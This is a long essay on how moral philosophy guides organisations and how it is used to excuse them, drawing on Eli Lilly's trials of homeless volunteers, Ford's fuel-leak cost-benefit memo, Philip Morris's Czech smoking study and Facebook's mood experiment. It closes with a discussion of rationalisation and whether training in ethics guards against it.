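# Ethics as a profession: how moral philosophy guides organisations and how it is used to excuse them

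## What ethicists do for organisations and how the job arose

Applied ethics is the use of moral philosophy to judge particular practices, such as a drug trial or a product launch. Since the 1970s, hospitals, governments and companies have increasingly appointed people to do this work. In the broad sense, an ethicist is anyone an organisation pays or appoints to give moral advice, whether a professor on a short contract, an employee or a member of an advisory board.

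In 1996 the drug company Eli Lilly needed ethical advice after the *Wall Street Journal* reported on its front page that it was recruiting homeless people for Phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in humans. All twelve volunteers the reporters interviewed were homeless and admitted to drinking heavily just before and after the trials. *Assessing Corporate Bioethics* (Brian, 2012) describes how Lilly hired four academics, among them the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, to examine its trial procedures and recommend changes. They interviewed trial staff, volunteers, charities for the homeless and members of a university ethics committee, then wrote the company a confidential report of about 80 pages.

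In that report, the consultants analysed what the trial sites were doing wrong and suggested counselling for addiction, job-search training and education for the volunteers. Lilly did not take up the suggestions on counselling and training. The consultants also concluded that recruiting homeless people is not wrong in itself and that no ethical argument justifies excluding all of them, which suited the company. They had bargained in advance for the right to publish their opinions, and in 2002 they published this argument in a journal. Critics often cite the article as a case of a drug company buying the ethics advice it wanted. Beauchamp defends it, and the consultants had a reason for their view, since groups such as the Salvation Army had convinced them that the freedom to take part mattered to homeless people because it let them earn a wage.

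So the same advice could have changed the trials or merely made them look respectable. It is hard to tell when moral philosophy changes what an organisation does and when it supplies excuses for decisions already made, because the theories, and often the people, are the same in both cases.

### The theories behind the advice

Facts about volunteers or customers alone cannot settle such questions. Berkey argues in *What Should Business Ethics Be?* that empirical research cannot show which values ought to guide a choice, so anyone who answers such a question takes a philosophical position, at least implicitly. Ethicists mostly draw on four families of theory.

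According to consequentialism, the right act is the available one with the best consequences. Its best-known form, the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, measures consequences by the wellbeing of everyone affected and counts each person equally. Since nobody knows the outcomes in advance, an adviser usually works with expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. For the Lilly trials, this means weighing the wages and the benefit to future patients against the chance of injury to volunteers whose drinking might make a drug more dangerous. Some consequentialists apply the test to general rules rather than single acts.

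Immanuel Kant's duty ethics limits what anyone may do for the sake of good results. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant stated one basic principle, the categorical imperative, in several ways. One version permits people to act only on a maxim (roughly, a personal policy and its purpose) that they could will as a universal law. Another requires them to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Every drug trial uses its volunteers as a means, so this version permits a trial only if it does not use them merely as a means. A Kantian adviser would ask whether the volunteers understood the risks and could have refused.

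T. M. Scanlon set out the standard version of contractualism in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this view, an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each objection must come from a single person, so small benefits to thousands of patients cannot together outweigh one volunteer's grave injury. An adviser would compare the strongest complaint a volunteer could make against allowing paid recruitment with the strongest complaint a homeless person could make against a ban that took away the wage.

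Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and starts from character. In a common modern formulation, a right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances, and the virtues are settled traits such as honesty, justice, courage and compassion. The theory relies on practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what a situation calls for, rather than on a formula for ranking outcomes. An adviser using it might ask what a fair and compassionate manager would do on learning that volunteers drank heavily up to the start of a trial.

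### Who does the work, and what they can decide

An academic consultant keeps a university post and sells advice by the task. The company chooses the consultant and pays the fee, and the consultant controls only what to write and, sometimes, what to publish. Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, gives examples of the work, such as giving an opinion on planned research, sitting on a standing board or analysing a particular issue. An essay in the London Review of Books listed GlaxoSmithKline, Pfizer, Genzyme and others, along with Lilly, as reported employers of bioethics consultants.

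A consultant's aims can also differ from a scholar's. In 1993 Andrew Stark, a critic of academic business ethics, complained that moral philosophers gave managers little concrete help because they defended duties too demanding for managers to accept. Berkey replies that a scholar asking what is right should not adjust the answer to what managers will do, though someone advising a company may reasonably aim to motivate them. A consultant has to work out what is right and also motivate managers to do it, and each concession made to persuade them moves the advice closer to what the client wanted to hear.

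In-house ethicists are employed by the organisations they advise. Lilly, for example, made Luann Van Campen its full-time bioethicist after she had spent ten years in its scientific communications work. She sorted the questions that research teams sent in, and she and the chair of the company's bioethics committee answered the simpler ones. Senior staff on the committee took broader questions at monthly meetings, and the hardest went to quarterly sessions with two outside consultants, one of whom was Beauchamp. Teams were free to ignore the advice. The committee had more influence over general policy, because its position papers, on topics such as stem cell research, could become company rules. Van Campen admitted to Brian that anyone committed to an employer has a bias, but she thought she had no stake in any particular drug because she belonged to no drug team. She could also see confidential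 research that an outsider might never hear of.

The company also appoints and pays its ethics and compliance officers, who are responsible for employees' ethical and lawful conduct. Den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues found in *Growth through ethical identity work* that co-workers see these officers as a threat and that the officers feel threatened in return. Their authority mainly covers breaches of existing law and company rules, and it is usually not their job to consider whether a lawful product should exist. At Lilly, the bioethics committee served only the research side and compliance sat on the business side, which left a gap. The committee had existed for almost a decade when the company received what was then the largest criminal fine in US history, for promoting its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa for unapproved uses. Beauchamp told Brian that most of the ethical conflicts concerned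 marketing, and that the consultants could not raise them.

Members of an ethics board are often outsiders who meet a few times a year at the company's invitation. SmithKline Beecham, a drug company that later became part of GlaxoSmithKline, set up the first private bioethics board, according to Brian. Its members were distinguished scholars, whom the company flew first class and who could only advise it. They debated broad questions two or three times a year and did not review research plans. Advanced Cell Technology, a small company working with human embryos and stem cells, showed its board research plans, but that board was also only advisory and met only when the chief executive called it. The members Brian interviewed there took no money.

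A research ethics committee can stop a project. In the United States it is called an institutional review board (IRB). The Code of Federal Regulations' section *IRB review of research* gives it authority to approve a study, require changes or reject it. Another section, *Review by Institution*, bars the institution's officials from approving a study that the committee has not approved. Universities run most of these committees. Each must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution.

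Independent committees, which belong to no hospital or university and include businesses that charge for review, have taken over much of the work. According to the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, their share of research on certain experimental drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. A 2025 report published by Swissinfo said that for-profit panels review more than half of US drug trials. Review committees can veto a study, but their remit is to judge whether it protects its volunteers, not whether the research is worth doing for society.

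### How the jobs arose

Research ethics committees appeared in the United States in the 1960s, after revelations of abuse in medical experiments. In 1974 the government created a National Commission to work out principles for research on human subjects. The commission published ten reports in four years, and many of its recommendations became law. Its Belmont Report of 1979 based the protection of volunteers on respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In 1976 a New Jersey court had to decide whether Karen Ann Quinlan's parents could have her ventilator removed after she suffered irreversible brain damage, and it recommended that hospitals set up ethics committees.

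This public work gave a generation of philosophers practice in advising officials, and companies later hired some of them. Beauchamp helped write the Belmont Report and, years later, helped Lilly draft its principles for medical research. He also wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress. Its four principles (autonomy, beneficence, avoiding harm, and justice) became a common working method in the field, and people can use them without choosing among the theories above.

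The compliance officer's job grew out of criminal law. In 1986 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal judges, held its first hearing on how to punish companies. Jackson and Grilli, in *The History of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, note that no witness there proposed leniency for a company that already had a compliance programme. Later witnesses did, and the idea entered the guidelines that took effect on 1 November 1991. A judge now sets the range of a company's fine from the seriousness of the offence and a culpability score. The score rises if management was involved in the crime, or if the company had offended before, violated an order or obstructed justice. It falls if the company had an effective compliance programme, reported the crime, cooperated or accepted responsibility.

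Companies responded quickly, and the number with ethics officers rose from 200 to 500 in six years, according to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*. In 2004 the Commission also required programmes to promote a culture that encourages ethical conduct as well as obedience to the law.

Only 11 of the 4,946 organisations that federal judges sentenced over thirty years received the discount for an effective programme (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*). This count is a poor measure of what programmes achieve, since a company is never sentenced if its programme prevents a crime or persuades prosecutors not to charge it. About 70% of the organisations sentenced also had fewer than 50 employees. For a large company, the bigger reward is the chance to avoid charges. Since 1999 federal prosecutors have considered the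 quality of a company's programme when deciding whether to charge it, and they have since made their tests more detailed.

Technology companies began building ethics teams from about 2016 without any comparable legal push. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people, most of them "ethics owners", meaning staff responsible for ethics across a company as others are for security. The paper traces these posts to a run of scandals, such as the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's part in the 2016 US election and the discovery of racial bias in facial recognition. Nearly all the interviewees named outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. They had no established practice to copy, and their companies were often unsure whether they should report to a technical executive or to someone who dealt with the outside world, such as the chief lawyer.

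*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a study based on 25 interviews with ethics workers, describes people who tried to change their companies through persuasion and diplomacy because the formal structures had not changed. AI companies have since hired philosophers too.

### Why companies ask

The law leaves some hard questions open. Van Campen, Poplazarova and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations for applying bioethics norms to a biopharmaceutical industry setting*, give examples from drug companies, including the use of human tissue samples and research in poor countries. Staff need to know whether something is permissible and, if so, how to do it. Research on children, for instance, is permissible only with special protections. Van Campen and colleagues all have industry experience and an interest in presenting their work as useful, but these questions would exist regardless of who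 raised them.

Another respectable reason to employ ethicists is to think through ethical questions in advance. Lilly's ethicists worked out a position on stem cells while the business side worked out its strategy, and Van Campen said that scientists then knew which collaborations they could pursue. The company's chief medical officer was less sure that the resulting paper had changed anyone's behaviour, because Lilly was doing so little work on stem cells.

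Reputation is harder to assess as a motive. Michael West, the chief executive who created the board at Advanced Cell Technology, told Brian that an ethics board makes a poor publicity tool because people assume that a company with one has something to hide. According to a column in Christianity Today, Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist who resigned from that board in protest, said the company was using his name without seeking his advice. Both accounts could be true, since a company may create a board for publicity and find that it works badly. Timing gives some support to the suspicion that companies create boards to protect their reputation, as all three boards that Brian studied began in anticipation of a public controversy or after one. But a company with honest doubts would also be most likely to look for help during a controversy. Mackie, Taylor and colleagues (2006), in *Lessons on Ethical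 Decision Making from the Bioscience Industry*, similarly link new corporate ethics programmes to governance scandals and the fall in trust that followed.

*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) takes the harsher view of technology companies. It argues that they want to escape a backlash without risking their business plans, and so adopt the kind of ethics that already fits their strategy. A company may also hope to delay regulation by showing that it can govern itself. Stark noted that several business scholars thought the main and proper goal of ethical management was to prevent new rules, and he did not condemn this view.

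Legal protection is the easiest bad motive to document, because the incentives are written down. One is the sentencing discount. Another comes from a 1996 Delaware ruling that directors have a duty to see that their company has adequate systems for reporting information. Lawyers widely understood the ruling to increase directors' personal liability. An ethics programme can serve as evidence that directors did their duty, whether or not it has changed a decision. One of the ethics owners told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. That gives a company a reason to heed advice that would prevent a scandal or a lawsuit, but not advice about a harm that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

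## How one moral theory can support opposite conclusions

An adviser who wants to please a client rarely has to distort a moral principle, because a principle can't decide a case by itself. Somebody has to add the facts, describe what the company would be doing, list the alternatives and decide how much weight each consideration gets. An interested party can influence any of these steps without changing the principle.

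A critic and a defender of Lilly's recruitment of homeless volunteers can both accept that a company may pay people to take a risk only if they understand it and could reasonably refuse the money. The two may disagree about a fact, such as whether men who drank heavily just before a trial understood what the staff told them. They may also agree on every fact but describe the recruitment differently. The critic may say that Lilly paid people to take risks when they had no other way to earn money, so they could hardly refuse. The defender may say that Lilly offered a wage to people whom other employers turned away, which gave them a choice they had lacked.

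The conclusion can also depend on which options are compared. If the only alternative to recruiting homeless people is to ban their recruitment, the ban looks harsh because it takes away income. If another option is to recruit them and pay for addiction treatment, recruitment without treatment becomes hard to defend. Lilly's consultants suggested something similar, counselling, but the company dropped the idea. Applying the word "reasonably" also involves weighing interests, because someone has to judge how badly off a person must be before refusing money is too much to ask.

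This can happen in good faith, because people who hope for a particular answer often check unwelcome facts more closely than welcome ones without noticing.

### The Ford memo

It is easier to see how people can reach the conclusion they want by choosing the weights when those weights are in dollars. In the early 1970s the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety rules for American cars, was planning to limit how much fuel a car could leak after rolling over. In 1973 two Ford employees, E. F. Grush and C. S. Saunby, wrote a memo comparing the rule's benefits with its cost. They relied on the consequentialist principle that a safety measure is justified only if it does more good than harm, both measured in money.

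Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) lists the cost of a change to reduce fuel leakage as $11 for each of 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks. The change would prevent 180 deaths by burning, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries, valued at $67,000 each, and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, valued at $700 each.

Cost: 12,500,000 × $11 = $137.5 million

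Benefit: (180 × $200,000) + (180 × $67,000) + (2,100 × $700) = $49.5 million

On these figures, the rule would cost nearly three times what its benefits are worth. The injuries and vehicles account for $13.5 million of the benefits, so preventing the 180 deaths would have to be worth another $124 million, or about $689,000 per death, for the benefits to equal the cost. Anyone who applies the same principle to the same facts but values a life above that amount must therefore favour the rule.

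The $200,000 came from NHTSA itself. According to Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), the article that made the memo famous, the agency had put the cost of a road death at $200,725 in 1972, under pressure from the carmakers, and Ford rounded it down. The agency's breakdown, reprinted in the magazine's *What's Your Life Worth?*, is mostly lost productivity, at $173,300, and includes $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering. Nobody the reporters asked, at Ford or in the government, could explain how the agency had arrived at the $10,000.

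Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues that a figure built from lost income is far too low, because it is meant to compensate survivors and leaves out what people would pay to lower their own risk of dying. He traces Ford's figure to court awards, but lost income makes up most of those too. He prefers the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from wages. If 10,000 workers each accept an extra $910 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 yearly risk of death, together they receive $9.1 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation adopted that figure in 2013. Consumer prices had risen about fivefold since 1973, so the memo's break-even price is roughly $3.6 million in 2013 money, or 40% of the official value.

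An interested party can also use wage-based figures to its advantage. Poorer people accept less money for the same risk, so a carmaker could argue for a lower value on the lives of people who buy its cheapest models. The department prevents this by using one value for everyone, which is itself a moral choice.

The memo's facts were also open to dispute. Grush and Saunby assumed one burn injury for every death, while Mother Jones cited a burn specialist, Andrew McGuire, who put the ratio at ten to one. Later estimates by Glenn Parsons of NHTSA help to explain the gap. In *Motor Vehicle Fires in Traffic Crashes*, Parsons (1990) estimated that about 1,000 car occupants died each year in crashes involving fire, 2,900 suffered serious injuries and another 7,100 had moderate or minor ones. That is ten injuries per death if all injuries are counted, but about three if only serious ones are. The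 memo's figure of $67,000 was for a serious burn. Parsons could not separate injuries caused by fire from those caused by the impact.

Mother Jones also disputed the $11. It obtained a confidential Ford analysis that put the cost of a rubber bladder inside the tank at $5.08 a car. The bladder had kept fuel from spilling in two tests. The results below use these alternatives in place of one or two of the memo's inputs.

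| Input changed | Benefit | Cost | Does the benefit exceed the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the memo's own figures) | $49.5m | $137.5m | No |
| Ten burn injuries for each death | $158.1m | $137.5m | Yes |
| Three burn injuries for each death | $73.7m | $137.5m | No |
| A part costing $5.08 | $49.5m | $63.5m | No |
| Three burn injuries for each death and a part costing $5.08 | $73.7m | $63.5m | Yes |

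The last row keeps the price of a life at $200,000 but changes two factual assumptions by amounts that an honest analyst might have accepted, and this reverses the answer. The reversal does not prove that the rule was worth having. Ford had tested the bladder in rear-end crashes, not rollovers, and witnesses at a later trial disagreed about whether it was practical.

The same choice can feel different depending on how it is described, even when each description is accurate and the underlying numbers don't change. An industry can say that the rule would cost $137.5 million, while a car buyer can say that it would cost $11 and lower the risk of burning to death by about one in 69,000. Viscusi points out that a jury sees a third version, in which $11 would have saved the person whose family is in court.

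### What the popular story gets wrong

According to the popular story, Ford knew that the fuel tank of the Pinto, its cheap small car, would burst in rear-end collisions, but didn't fix it because compensating victims would cost less. Mother Jones started this story by reporting that Ford delayed changes for eight years because its own cost-benefit analysis showed that making them sooner wouldn't be profitable.

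Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, disputed the story in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to Overlawyered's *About auto litigation* (1999), an essay on a website hostile to such lawsuits, Schwartz found that the memo covered American cars in general and never mentioned what lawsuits might cost. It concerned rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and it put a price on life because it was written for regulators who did the same. The magazine's own reporting supports part of this. Its table was headed as an analysis of the rollover test, and its article described how Ford's chief safety lobbyist attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation.

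So the memo is poor evidence that Ford traded its own customers' lives against court settlements. The Pinto's crash tests are better evidence against the car. Ford ran eleven before production began, at an average of 31 miles per hour, and the fuel tank survived in only three. Each of those three cars had a protective part that Ford left out of the production model. One of the parts was a plastic baffle that weighed a pound and cost a dollar. In 1978 Ford recalled the Pinto and fitted a plastic shield in front of the tank.

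Even the Pinto's safety record depends on which deaths one counts, so a defender and a critic of Ford could each cite a true statistic. The notes to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) reproduce Schwartz's figures. For deaths of all kinds, the Pinto's rate was 8.7% below the average for cars of its size in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. Its rate of fatal accidents with fire was close to average, at 7.0 per million cars against 7.3. Its rate of deaths in rear-end crashes with fire, the danger at issue, was about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Schwartz warned against relying on that last comparison, partly because it included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back.

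### Regulators using the same method

Despite Ford's memo, NHTSA required protection against rollover leaks in new cars from 1975, and against rear and side impacts soon after. It then used the same kind of calculation as the memo to check whether the rule had been worthwhile. Parsons (1983), in *Evaluation of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 301-75, Fuel System Integrity*, estimated that the standard added $8.50 to the cost of a car, or $85 million a year, and prevented 400 deaths a year. That is about $212,500 per death avoided, before counting injuries, so the rule was worth its cost at almost any value of a life above the memo's.

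Seven years later, Parsons reached a different result using far more data than the earlier estimate, which had rested on three years of data from one state. The standard had cut fires in car crashes by 14%, at a cost of $9.70 a car, but had not significantly reduced deaths. If the standard saved no lives, putting a higher price on a life would not help justify it, because that price would be multiplied by zero. The agency and author were the same both times and had no evident stake in either answer, but changing one factual premise removed the main reason for the rule.

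The method still supports many safety rules. The Department of Transportation has used the value of a statistical life to judge standards for roof strength and tyre-pressure monitors. In 2009 it set that value at $6.0 million, and NHTSA applied it to its crash standards. Viscusi applies the same method to General Motors (GM), which for years left a faulty ignition switch in several models. GM linked thirteen deaths to the switch. Valued at $9.1 million each, those deaths come to $118 million, more than the $100 million a recall would have cost. At Ford's 1973 value of a life, adjusted for inflation, the benefit would have been about $14 million and the recall would have looked wasteful. Viscusi's calculation uses deaths that GM could not have counted in advance, but an administrator later accepted fifty death claims, so the case for a recall was stronger than his figures imply.

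### Whose losses go into the sum

Ford's analysts counted deaths as a loss, but in a study for the tobacco company Philip Morris, consultants counted some of the consequences of early death as a gain. The study became public in July 2001, and CNN's *Morris study blasted* (2001) reported that anti-smoking groups seized on it.

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little's *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000) estimated that smoking had left Czech public finances 5,815 million koruna better off in 1999, or about $150 million. Tobacco taxes brought in 20,270 million, and the state saved another 1,193 million on health care, pensions and housing for smokers who died early. Smoking cost the state 15,647 million, mostly for treating illness.

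The savings from early deaths caused the outrage, but the consultants' conclusion did not depend on them. Without those savings, the state still comes out 4,622 million koruna ahead. The consultants also counted as a loss the 1,367 million in income tax that smokers who died early would have paid, so by their own figures early deaths cost the treasury slightly more than they saved. The surplus came from taxes, which only move money from smokers to the state.

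The consultants estimated that smoking killed 22,000 people, who lost an average of 5.23 years each, or about 115,000 years of life in total. They counted the pensions saved and taxes lost over those years but gave the years themselves no value. If they had valued each year at more than about 50,500 koruna (some $1,300), the loss would have outweighed the entire surplus. A defender of smoking could fairly ask to count the pleasure of smoking as a benefit, but the report omitted that too. The consultants wrote that they had not considered private costs and that nobody should use the result to judge whether smoking was good or bad for society. Philip Morris steered the result through the question it paid them to answer.

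Eva Kralikova, a Czech expert on quitting smoking, told Radio Prague in *Controversial Philip Morris report* that by the logic of the Philip Morris study, the government should kill everyone on the day they retire. This is a good objection to judging what is right by its effect on the state's budget, but a utilitarian would agree with it, because utilitarians count people's wellbeing, not government finances. Philip Morris apologised and, according to SourceWatch's *Philip Morris Czech Report*, conceded that funding and releasing the study had shown "terrible judgment".

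### Consent as a formality

Someone who wants a particular conclusion from a duty-based theory can't get it by adjusting the values assigned to outcomes, but they can change how they describe the act. In practical ethics, Kant's rule against using people merely as a means has become a demand to respect their autonomy, usually by obtaining their consent. A company can then claim to satisfy the rule by obtaining something it calls consent.

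In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, to see whether the mood of their own posts changed. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014. They wrote that users had given informed consent because everyone agrees to Facebook's data policy when opening an account. The journal later printed a note of concern that the company's methods might not have fully met the principles of informed consent, since people had no chance to opt out.

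The people in that dispute disagreed about what counts as consent, not about whether to respect autonomy. Tom Beauchamp, who advised Lilly, and Ruth Faden had distinguished two senses of consent decades earlier in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In the first, people consent when they understand what someone proposes and freely authorise it. In the second, they consent when they complete whatever procedure an institution or the law accepts. Clicking a box is consent in the second sense, even if the person understands nothing. An adviser who argues from the value of autonomy but checks only the procedure has switched from the first sense to the second.

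Opponents can also use the principle of informed consent to condemn nearly every trial and product by insisting on complete understanding. Few patients fully understand a drug trial, and hardly anyone understands all the software they use. The Belmont Report bases consent on whether people received the information, understood it and chose freely, but someone still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

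Kant's test of universal law can also support opposite conclusions. In "Modern Moral Philosophy" (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe objected that the test is useless until someone settles which description of an act it should examine. "I will deceive users for profit" fails, because nobody could rely on what companies told them if every company did the same. "I will study how people respond to ordinary variations in a service they have joined" seems to pass, yet both might describe the same week at Facebook. Kantians reply that the maxim must be the one the person really acts on, including the purpose. That rules out convenient descriptions in principle, but an outsider has to infer the real purpose from evidence the company holds.

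### Reasoning from cases

Casuists try to avoid this problem by starting from cases instead of theories. They ask how closely a doubtful case resembles a settled one, such as a doctor experimenting on a patient in secret, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong. Catholic priests developed the method in great detail in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries because they had to judge the particular sins that people confessed.

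The reputation of casuistry, the practice of settling moral questions case by case, never recovered after the French mathematician Blaise Pascal attacked the Jesuits, a Catholic order known for its lenient confessors, in satirical letters in 1656 and 1657. In *Provincial Letters, Letter V*, a Jesuit explains probabilism, the doctrine that a person in doubt may follow any "probable" opinion, meaning one with respectable support, even if the opposite opinion is better supported. He adds that one serious scholar may be enough to make an opinion probable, and that a confessor must then absolve a penitent who followed it. Because both strict and lax Jesuit authors were in print, people could find a learned opinion to support nearly anything they wanted to do. Companies now do something similar when they ask several advisers and use only the favourable answer, a practice called opinion shopping.

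The seventh letter is about directing the intention, which allowed people to do a forbidden thing by attending to a permitted purpose. The Church banned duels, but in one of Pascal's examples a gentleman who has been challenged may walk to the field, stroll about, and defend himself if his challenger attacks. Each step is innocent as described, but the two men still fight a duel. In a commercial example from the eighth letter, a borrower buys goods on credit at a high price and at once sells them back to the same merchant for a lower price in cash. This was a loan at interest, which the Church forbade, presented as two sales.

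Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended casuistry in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They accepted that Pascal had found real abuses but thought his readers had wrongly condemned the whole practice because of them. Probabilism was meant to stop confessors from imposing the strictest view where learned opinion was divided. Casuists had criticised many of the laxest conclusions before popes condemned them. Jonsen and Toulmin's main evidence came from the National Commission that produced the Belmont Report, which Jonsen had served on and Toulmin had worked for. They recalled that the commissioners, who came from different religions and philosophies, usually agreed on which kinds of research were acceptable and disagreed only when each explained why.

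This shows that reasoning from cases can produce agreement, though under favourable conditions. The commissioners had no product to sell and had to convince one another, whereas Pascal's penitents chose their own adviser and needed to convince nobody else. An interested party can also steer the method by choosing the starting case. Paying homeless people to test drugs resembles paying miners to do dangerous work, but it also resembles buying a kidney from someone in debt, and the choice of comparison largely determines the conclusion. A critic can at least challenge that choice by offering a closer case or pointing to a difference that matters.

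### When the facts are false

All these examples start from principles that both sides could accept. Yet Buchanan (2009) complains in *Philosophy and public policy* that ethicists spend nearly all their effort on finding the right principles. He argues that the gravest wrongs often result from false factual beliefs, which can lead people with sound moral motives to do terrible things, and he calls this the subversion of morality. People cannot check most of what they believe, so they depend on experts and institutions for their facts, and anyone who feeds them false ones can exploit their conscience. Buchanan therefore wants practical ethicists to study how people ought to form beliefs, and what habits and institutions would protect them from being misled.

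According to Mother Jones, Ford's campaign against the fuel standard relied almost entirely on factual claims. The company told regulators that car fires were a minor problem. When studies contradicted that, it argued that rear-end collisions were rare and, after more studies, that most victims would have died from the impact anyway. A regulator who cared only about saving lives and believed these claims would have dropped the standard. NHTSA spent years testing the claims while the cars stayed on sale.

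A convenient claim can still be partly true. Mother Jones cited a study that put deaths by burning at more than 3,000 a year, while Parsons later counted about 1,600 deaths a year in all vehicles involved in fire crashes, whether or not the fire killed the victim. Fires fell but deaths did not, as one would expect if many victims had died of the impact. An ethicist would have been wrong to dismiss the claim about impact because of who was making it, but would have had no good reason to accept it untested. Few philosophers are trained to settle such a question, which supports Buchanan's view that they need to know whose word to rely on.

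False beliefs do not explain every disagreement. The $200,000 that Grush and Saunby used was the official cost of a road death. People who knew exactly where it came from could still argue about whether to use it, because the price of a life is a moral premise even when it appears in a table of data.

### Does a flexible theory guide anyone?

A theory can guide people even when they use it to argue for opposite conclusions, because those arguments cannot all be sound. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder professed utilitarianism, critics again charged that the theory can justify anything and so seems to guide nobody. They overlooked whether the justifications are sound. Ford's calculation supports opposite conclusions only when people put different premises into it, and those premises cannot all be true. Once the principle is fixed, anyone who opposes the rollover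 rule has to say that a life is worth less than $0.69 million, that the memo overstated the deaths and injuries, or that the change would cost more than $11. Other people can test each of these claims.

Mother Jones despised the practice of pricing lives and Viscusi recommends it, yet both could attack the figure of $200,000 per life because the memo stated it. A manager who rejected the rule on instinct would have given them no figure to attack.

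The reply is weaker where no evidence could settle a premise. No calculation can show whether clicking a box counts as consent, or how desperate a volunteer must be before an offer of money becomes exploitation. Critics can still ask the people concerned whether they recognise the description, and whether a company would accept the same description from a rival. These questions rule out some answers but do not always leave only one. When several remain, the theory helps people see what they disagree about but does not settle what they should do.

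The reply also works only if outsiders can see the premises. Ford's table became public because the company had sent it to the government, but its analysis of the $5.08 bladder was confidential and reached Mother Jones some other way. Companies have since learned to write less down. According to Viscusi, American juries have ordered a carmaker to pay more than $100 million in punitive damages in ten cases, and in five of them part of the complaint was that the company had carried out an analysis of this kind. He would give companies legal protection if they used the regulators' method. He suspects that such verdicts shaped the culture at GM, though he grants that nobody has shown this. GM told staff in a memo to keep words such as "defect" and "safety" out of their reports. The 315-page investigation of the ignition switch mentions no study that weighed its risks against the cost of a repair,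 and GM officials had classed the fault as a matter of customer convenience.

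## Rationalisation and whether training in ethics protects against it

Ford's representatives replaced each claim about car fires with another when studies contradicted it. They may have been lying, or they may have believed each new claim because they needed it. If they believed the claims, they were rationalising, which a company's ethicist can do as easily as its lobbyist.

### What rationalisation is

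Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, say that a person rationalises when they favour a conclusion because of something that isn't evidence for it, such as self-interest, and this preference biases how they search for arguments and judge them. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 note in change instead of a $1 note. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that anyone so careless shouldn't be selling newspapers, that a couple of last week's papers were wet, and that nearly everybody keeps extra change. If she had watched a stranger pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

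Dana isn't lying, because she accepts the reasons she gives, at least for the moment. Nor has she made an honest mistake, which can happen without any preference for the conclusion. Parsons's first estimate of the lives saved by the fuel-leak standard seems to have been such a mistake. An argument can also suit the speaker without being a rationalisation. A drug company's scientist profits when people believe that its drug is safe, but if the same trial results would convince a rival's scientist, the belief doesn't depend on the profit.

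Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion can also be legitimate. If an ice cream makers' association published a study claiming that ice cream adds three years to life, readers would rightly look for a flaw, because they would have good reason to expect one.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions to ask in a doubtful case. Would the person have been just as confident of the conclusion without these arguments? Would the arguments have seemed good enough if the person had not wanted the conclusion? Both answers suggest that Dana is rationalising. She would have found another excuse if the newspapers had not been wet, and she would have seen that all her excuses were bad if the $20 had not been at stake.

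No outsider can know whether the consultants who told Eli Lilly that it could recruit homeless volunteers would have said the same if the Salvation Army had told them the opposite, or whether the argument that homeless people should be free to earn a wage would have persuaded them if they had not been paid. The consultants themselves may not know either.

The questions can also mislead. A strongly motivated person may give up a conclusion after failing to find any plausible argument for it, and a habitual rationaliser sometimes hits on an excellent argument. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also describe people who start out biased, look into the matter, find fully satisfactory reasons for what they already thought, and from then on believe it for those reasons.

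The quality of an argument does not show how someone arrived at it. A valid argument is still valid if someone was paid to find it, and replying "you would say that" does not refute it. But the origin matters because someone who has looked only for support for one conclusion will usually be too confident in it, even when it is true. Refuting their stated reason also does not change their mind, because their belief never depended on it and they find another. Ford's successive claims about fires fit that pattern, though a series of deliberate lies would look the same.

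A rationalisation can also affect people who reason impartially. After deciding that she could keep her $20, Dana may later conclude that another customer may keep his extra change too, even though she has nothing to gain from it. Her inference is fair, but it rests on her earlier rationalisation. An ethicist who trusts a company's description of its own product and reasons carefully from it is in much the same position.

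### Why training might make no difference

One would expect philosophers to do better than Dana, because they practise analysing arguments and, in some studies, outperform other educated people at evaluating evidence and at simple sums designed to prompt a hasty wrong answer.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that training in ethics protects much against rationalisation, because people who get better at finding weak points in arguments also get better at finding arguments. A professional ethicist who wants to steal a library book can probably construct a defence from half a dozen moral theories. Psychologists have found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of intelligence, and on some measures the people who reason most deliberately handle evidence in a more partisan way. Answers to moral questions also depend heavily on what a person finds plausible, and preferences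 can influence that at every step.

Self-examination does not solve the problem either. Most people think they are less biased than others, so people who look for bias in themselves tend to find none and become more confident.

### Experiments on philosophers' judgement

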